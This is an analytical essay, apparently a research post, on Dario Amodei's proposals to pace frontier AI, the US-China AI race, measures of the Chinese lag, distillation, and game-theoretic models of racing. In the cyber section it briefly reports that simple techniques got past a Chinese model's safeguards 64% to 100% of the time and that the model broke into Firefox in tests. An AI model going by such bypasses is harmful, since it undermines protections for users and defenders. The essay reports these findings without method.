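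The clause means that American developers can slow down only for as long as their lead over China lasts. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which seems to be more than the lead allows. In May, Anthropic estimated that the lead was at least several months, short of the 12–24 months it wanted. On Amodei's terms, American developers could not safely take a year or two unless the lead grew or China slowed down as well.

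China therefore also serves as a reason for tighter controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation. This is the buffer argument from his earlier writings on export controls, but he now had a proposal for how to use the buffer.

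In the third step, China becomes a partner. He was more specific in November, when he wrote that the United States should try to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, thinks Amodei's aims are incompatible because Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The aims are not strictly incompatible, since a government that expects to fall further behind may prefer an agreement to a contest it is losing. But an agreement on pace would tend to preserve whatever gap existed at signing, and the controls are meant to make that gap as wide as possible, so Beijing has an obvious reason to wait until it has caught up.

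### A proposed law and a fourteen-day wait

On 30 November Amodei added an outline for a federal law. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents, and assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also have to give evaluators employee-like access. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

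The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei notes that developers have done this in small ways for years, for example when a model writes code to filter training data. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding. He suggests that a company that develops a significantly more capable model should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

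Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and that he would not let companies escape liability for harm by complying with it. On China, Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain its rival and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs three export-control bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The January essay treated China as a reason why democracies could not slow down at all, but by November China was a reason to slow down by a limited amount while tightening export controls.

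Anthropic promised to start with a much shorter wait of 14 days between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving AI capabilities. It is also delaying one large training run by six weeks, though its other research will continue.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these proposals. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement to a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the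 meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All these figures are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on the project's view that AI will soon speed up its own development enormously.

On these estimates, the proposed law would roughly fit inside an American lead of several months, so it is consistent with the China clause, but it would fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous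 point, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

Competition with China doesn't easily explain why Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants the law to make everyone wait 60 or more. The American lead over China is the same in both cases, but if Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI and Google can keep using their newest models for research. Rivalry between the companies is the likelier reason, although Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, and a company trying something new might start small even without rivals.

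Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much delay the safety work needs. Amodei writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and he says little in the November essay about international coordination. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He seems to think American developers could get most of the way to safety without the agreement with China that Lifland considers essential.

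### Rivals and the White House respond

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also promised to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, which committed OpenAI to the first step. The reply set no limit on the pace of research and did not mention China.

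Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". xAI competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic also pays another of his companies, SpaceX, about $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). At that rate, about $15 billion a year of SpaceX's revenue depends on Anthropic's continued growth.

President Trump refused to slow down and responded with what Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls "a storm of Truth Social posts" about winning. Leavy thinks Trump's instincts were right and that China would benefit from an American slowdown. Amodei's plan tries to avoid this by keeping any slowdown shorter than America's lead, but a president who wants the largest possible lead can still object to giving up any of it.

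At the end of September, however, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the executives who met Trump included Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

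Amodei counts the Accord as progress because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. It gave him much of his first step on a voluntary basis, but his second step made no similar progress. Trump used the same occasion to call for more data centres, and companies that accept audits can keep developing models as fast as before.

### Charges of self-interest

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a chief executive's personal post much like White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a state-media report carried by People's Daily Online, attributed Amodei's position to business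 motives. Anthropic does compete with Chinese open-source models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out, and that would give it a reason to want them restricted.

The *Global Times* article makes the commercial case in more detail. Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell $100 billion in shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The company had also made computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, argues that the leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers, and that talk of safety could help Anthropic present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University expects testing and audits to slow smaller companies more than the leaders.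 David Sacks, by then a former White House official, disagrees with Zhang and Liu about who should win the AI race, but he suspects Anthropic of the same motive and called the plan "regulatory capture".

The computing deals are weak evidence of bad faith. Amodei proposes to keep building more capable models at a slower rate, and he would need the chips for that, as well as for serving customers and doing safety research. The share sale is harder to reconcile with his proposal. Karpf, who believes that Amodei means what he writes, observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also considers Anthropic to be winning the competition among American companies, and the leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. Amodei nearly concedes this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".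 Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also thinks the proposal may be sincere but would suit the frontier developers, who could use the time to deal with problems caused by their models' rapid improvement.

Self-interest explains the call for joint limits better than it explains what Anthropic does alone. A company that only wanted to freeze its lead would not need to keep its newest model from its own researchers for two weeks. But the sacrifice is small, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

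Chinese developers feel similar pressure. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote about it in a September blog post, which *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. He feels he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because if he slacked off, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He also wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He justifies building frontier AI partly by this distrust, much as Anthropic's Amodei justifies it partly by what authoritarian governments would do with the technology.

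### How the executives differ

In 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America. The warning came in a list of requests to an administration that wanted to beat China. In May 2026, four months before Amodei published his third step, Lehane proposed a system of global governance for AI that could include China. A company can sincerely want both the things on that list and global rules for AI, but a reader who saw only one of the texts would get the wrong idea of how OpenAI talks about China.

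The policy writer Dean Ball proposed one of the federal bills whose costs Scott Alexander estimated. Ball reportedly disagrees with Amodei's framing of the contest with China. People can support safety rules for frontier developers without accepting Amodei's account of why America must stay ahead.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, seldom speaks of China. Google's 2025 response to the White House also barely mentioned the country. Hassabis may worry less about China than Amodei does, or he may just see less use in talking about it. Google DeepMind competes at the frontier with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hassabis has explained why without relying on the threat of a Chinese rival.

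## Whether China is running the same race

Debates about whether China is racing often treat its government, its companies and their models as a single competitor. But Beijing could care mostly about factories while DeepSeek tries to build AGI, and DeepSeek could come close to the American developers without Beijing having planned it. American talk of a race could also change what Beijing or DeepSeek wants, so even if China wasn't racing in 2025, it might have started since.

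### What Beijing has planned

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a House committee much the same account in April 2026. Transformer also quotes Chan, so the two accounts aren't fully independent, but Chan told the committee that export controls are a critical tool, a view many of the sceptics would not share.

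The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to promise that China will "explore development paths" for it. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls on semiconductors, and Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. The plan also gives priority to embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, which is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chinese planners were clearly willing to order a crash programme for chips, but they didn't order one for AGI.

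The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, may suggest a less ambitious goal than the English one. It translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

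Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. Pooling would matter more in China than in the United States, where the government hasn't pooled compute either and nobody concludes from this that companies aren't racing. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The largest American developers can each assemble enough chips for a frontier training run, while Chinese companies divide a much smaller total. If Beijing wanted AGI urgently, combining those companies' chips would be one of the quickest ways to make a very large training run possible.

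China could also buy more chips, but Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington had cleared it for sale. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 or so left in Hong Kong would have added roughly a quarter to the 2.5 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks China can use. A government that expected AGI within two years, and expected the first to build it to dominate everyone else, would be unlikely to block those chips to protect Huawei's sales. Beijing seems to care more about independence from American suppliers, which brings benefits over a decade.

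This is probably the best evidence that the Chinese state isn't rushing to build AGI, although it doesn't rule out a secret project or a later change of mind. It also doesn't mean that Beijing isn't competing. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their budgets are much smaller than those of the American companies. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. That average is about nine times Alibaba's annual figure, though some of the money pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers.

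Chan blames both export controls and limited capital for this difference in spending, which sceptics treat as a sign that Chinese companies aren't serious about AGI. A company that can't raise the money or legally buy the best chips will spend less on them however much it wants AGI.

Chinese developers have responded by making their models cheaper to train and run. Many use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text. Others store the model's numbers less precisely, or simplify the way it relates each word to the rest of a long document. Chan lists efficiency as one of the separate races China is running. But he also says these companies turned to it "to keep pace with American AI labs", so it is at least partly a way of staying in the American race.

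Some Chinese scientists want AGI but expect to reach it by another route. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will produce it. According to Transformer, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. A scientist with that view could want AGI as much as Altman does and still invest in robots. An American who looked only for giant data centres would miss that work, though this route to AGI might also take longer.

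Chinese companies' habit of giving their models away suggests that they are competing for adoption. Developers now download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, within two weeks of launching it. A company that expected its next model to bring lasting dominance would probably keep it private. These companies seem to want both AGI and customers, and so far they haven't had to choose between them.

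### How to count the months

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to about eight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the simplest method. For each model whose weights a developer published, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between the two releases. He takes the scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

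Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that date with 368.

According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October. Using that date, Moonshot took only 52 days to match Fable 5.1. This is the best figure for how quickly Moonshot caught up, while 93 days better describes how old the best downloadable model's abilities were in December.

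Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with America. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among developers that publish their weights. A closed Chinese model could be closer to the frontier than Kimi, and American developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders.

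The choice of tests makes a larger difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

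1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It chooses the estimates that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

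DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows the shortest lag it has recorded.

| Estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
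| DeepSeek's benchmark results, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

V4 Pro does best on public tests. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus in all three mathematics contests. It trailed Opus by more on private tests. It scored 44% against 60% for Opus on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 63% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

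*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found across 17 benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model for the tests that customers watch. American developers can do this too, so it explains the larger gap on private tests only if developers of open models do it more, or if their models handle unfamiliar work less well.

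CAISI's weighting also lengthens the measured lag, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro is weak, count as much as science and mathematics. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Eight months is therefore probably closer to the true lag on difficult, unfamiliar tasks. On the mathematics contests, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 95% or more, which leaves little room to measure a lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* addresses this problem by dividing the past few years into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each.

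In cybersecurity the lag is longer than the one Raschka found for Kimi. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) calculated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched a Claude model from June on three new simulated networks, and concludes that the gap has broadly held.

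A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, especially when the leading models are improving quickly. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint American and British test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. On general ability, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. It compares the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

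Developers that trail the leaders can also build dangerous models before they catch up. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 arrived five months after Mythos Preview, and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The American lead matters to people who defend computer systems mostly because it gives them time to prepare.

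### How much Chinese developers depend on American models

A developer can stay a few months behind the leader by doing its own research or by distilling the leader's models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distillation, and the fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, which spread requests across networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from.

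A developer can distil a stronger model without knowing how that model got its abilities. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation contain far less text than the trillions of words that developers use in the first stage of training, so they are more likely to help with skills that developers add later, such as programming or using other software.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, and better defences against distillation would leave them further behind. If they depend on it only a little, they could keep improving during an American pause and might eventually overtake American developers. Amodei's limit on how much democracies can slow down therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which nobody has measured well.

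*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes how Chinese developers went quiet for more than two months after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences. From late July 2026 they released fast, cheap models but no flagships, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one strong model after another. Some people in China took the silence as an admission that the accusations were true.

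Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, and Moonshot had already said that K3's improvement came from original design work. K3.1 Pro also caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 in 52 days, which left little time to copy that model. But Moonshot could have learned from older models, used answers it had collected earlier or got around the new defences. The silence isn't strong evidence of dependence on distillation either, because developers often go a few months between flagships.

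Chan's middle position seems the most likely. He thinks distillation helps but can't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. They could probably build good models without distillation, only later. If the accusations are right, they also show how badly some Chinese companies want frontier abilities, since a company that cared only about selling cheap AI to factories would have less reason to run thousands of fake accounts.

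### Whether American talk makes China race

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

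This is a second-hand report of one person's remark, but it is plausible that Chinese opponents of regulation point to the United States, just as American opponents point to China. The complaint was about safety rules, though, and doesn't show that anyone in Beijing decided to pursue AGI.

In September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had to join an arms race, and he mainly blamed other companies' progress. He didn't limit this to American companies, and a better model from Alibaba or Moonshot would threaten his job just as much. Chinese companies also compete with each other, and that competition would push people like Liu to work faster even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

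His other motive does depend on what Americans say and do. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and that this was also why he chose DeepSeek and stayed there. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China. Chinese media, including the state-owned outlet Yicai, covered the post sympathetically, and online comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Zhang concludes that the Chinese technologists in closest contact with American AI are starting to believe that anti-Chinese ideology is the only motive behind it. Online comments are a poor sample of engineers' opinions, but they suggest that some Chinese researchers now have a political reason to work on frontier models as well as a commercial one.

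State policy shows no comparable sign of change. By March 2026, Chinese officials had heard years of American warnings about losing a race to AGI and still promised only to explore AGI. If such talk alone could make Beijing race, it should have had some effect by then.

American policy has had a clearer effect on China than American speeches have, especially in chips. Brookings credits two rounds of controls with pushing China's semiconductor programme "into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer, and the Biden administration followed with the rules of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had almost 41%. Since 2014 China had been planning to lead the industry by 2030, so the controls sped up an existing effort. The belief in a race to AGI helped to produce those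 controls, and so contributed to a real contest, but over chips rather than AGI.

Talk of a race has not prevented all cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and on further talks, even though Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. Earlier in the year, the two governments had been considering official discussions, with Scott Bessent leading the American side. According to Transformer, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

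The agreement is a problem for critics who think the race framing rules out cooperation, but it doesn't show that either country is holding back. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. A hotline helps two governments manage an accident, and they may have more reason to want one if they expect to keep competing. Talks about inspections or limits on training would be better evidence of restraint.

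### Signs of a state-led race

The clearest sign of a state-led Chinese race would be an order to pool compute. Beijing might tell Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to give chips to one national project, or send most of the country's new chips to a single developer. Wider use of AI doesn't require pooling, and pooling would hurt the companies that lost chips. Beijing would therefore have little reason to order it unless it wanted a much larger training run.

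A change in import policy would be almost as strong a sign that China is running the same race. If officials suddenly let companies buy every American chip they could get, at Huawei's expense, they would be prioritizing the next two years over the next ten. A plan that set a deadline and a budget for AGI, and applied the "extraordinary measures" now reserved for semiconductors, would also be hard to explain any other way.

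Secrecy would be more ambiguous, because Moonshot might decide to keep its weights private, as most American developers do, simply to make more money. If several Chinese developers stopped publishing weights in the same month, and their researchers also stopped publishing and travelling, a government order would be the more likely explanation. If a Chinese model beat every American one on private tests, that would show that its developer no longer depended on copying, but not that the state was in charge.

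More chip factories and power stations would give Washington much weaker evidence that China is racing for AGI. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and it has uses for that electricity throughout its economy. It also wants chips for cars, phones, robots and weapons, whether or not it ever decides to race.

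## Which rival sets an American developer's pace

Chinese developers release models a few months behind American ones, whatever the Chinese government intends. An American developer that wants two more months for safety work therefore has competitors behind it in both countries. A simple theoretical model of why a competitor's lag matters helps identify which of them makes the developer hurry.

### Why a close rival makes a developer less careful

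*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

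A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's level, s. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

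In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capabilities run from 0 to 1, and when enmity is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A leader that is 0.4 ahead accepts a 60% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts 90%. Extra teams raise the risk mainly by shrinking the lead. With randomly drawn capabilities, the average gap between first and second is a third when two teams compete and a sixth when five do, and the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. But extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

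The model gives all teams the same enmity, which is probably its least realistic assumption for a contest that includes both American and Chinese companies. If enmity can differ, each rival sets its own limit of Δ/e, and the leader has to respect the lowest. A Chinese rival three times as far behind as an American one would then set the tighter limit only if its enmity were more than three times as great. That is possible, since Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, which suggests very high enmity. In this model, only the follower's enmity limits the leader's caution, so Chinese fear of an Anthropic victory makes Anthropic less careful, but Amodei's fear of a Chinese victory does not.

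In the model, teams choose their level of safety once and one team wins everything, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can do quite well in second place. Safety also always slows teams down in the model, but in practice some safety work improves the product.

These simplifications matter most for the model's conclusion about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a period of restraint more tempting. This result seems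 the better guide because real developers do watch and respond to each other. It supports letting outside evaluators see unreleased models.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that competition doesn't always make firms rush. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing stops being stable, because each firm would lose its future profits in a disaster. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

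*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game with the same three ranges. If each of two players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, being unsafe is the only stable choice when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and being safe is the only stable one when it is above about 92%. The main finding, stated in the title, suggests that the company in second place deserves at least as much attention as the leader.

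### A worked example: one month and three months

In a hypothetical example, Company A, an American developer, is about to finish a dangerous new model. Its nearest American rival, B, is one month behind, and the nearest Chinese developer, C, is three months behind. A wants to spend two extra months on safety.

| | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 3 |
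| A waits two months alone | Month 2 | Month 1 | Month 3 |
| A and B both wait two months | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| A and B both wait four months | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 3 |

If A waits alone, B catches up after one month, while C is still behind. If A and B wait together, B can't overtake A, so A can wait up to three months before C catches up. C catches B after only two months, so the American company in second place has more reason than the leader to cite China against a long joint pause.

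Competition among American companies explains why one company doesn't wait alone, while competition with China limits how long they could all wait together. Both explanations can be correct, but they support different policies. An executive may say that China prevents the company from waiting two months, but if American companies have no agreement to slow down, an American rival would pass it before a Chinese developer did.

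The example assumes that C keeps its speed whatever the Americans do. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they rely on distillation. If C were delayed half as long as the Americans, A could wait six months instead of three. In general, A could wait as long as its lead divided by 1 − f, where f is C's delay as a fraction of the American delay. Nobody has measured f well. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI guardrails.

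*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much a joint slowdown might achieve. In the model, three laboratories compete while AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If one laboratory adopts the slower rate alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

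Gan attributes the haste to the contest for commercial leadership and to each laboratory bearing only part of the danger its speed creates. Averaged over the two ways of doing the calculation, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. These numbers aren't evidence about why real companies hurry, because the 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the research effort he has assumed.

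The model's best outcome also requires 51 months of extra time, and no estimate puts America's lead over China anywhere near that long. Another of the model's remedies is for every laboratory to publish its findings at once, so that none could get ahead and all would slow down. But Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too. A policy that ended the race among American companies could therefore use up their lead over Chinese ones.

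### Competitors in the safety policies

The best evidence of competitive pressure is in the safety policies developers write to govern their own conduct. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first such policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models became more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and gave competition as a main reason.

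Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

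Here Anthropic itself links a weaker safety promise to its competitors, so we don't have to infer the cause from timing. The evidence is still limited, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and Kaplan didn't say which competitors he meant. Blaming competitors is also convenient for a company that wants more freedom, much as blaming China is. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. American regulators have the most power over American companies, so the two men were probably thinking of each other's companies at least as much as DeepSeek.

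The current version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as it needs to in order to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
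- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

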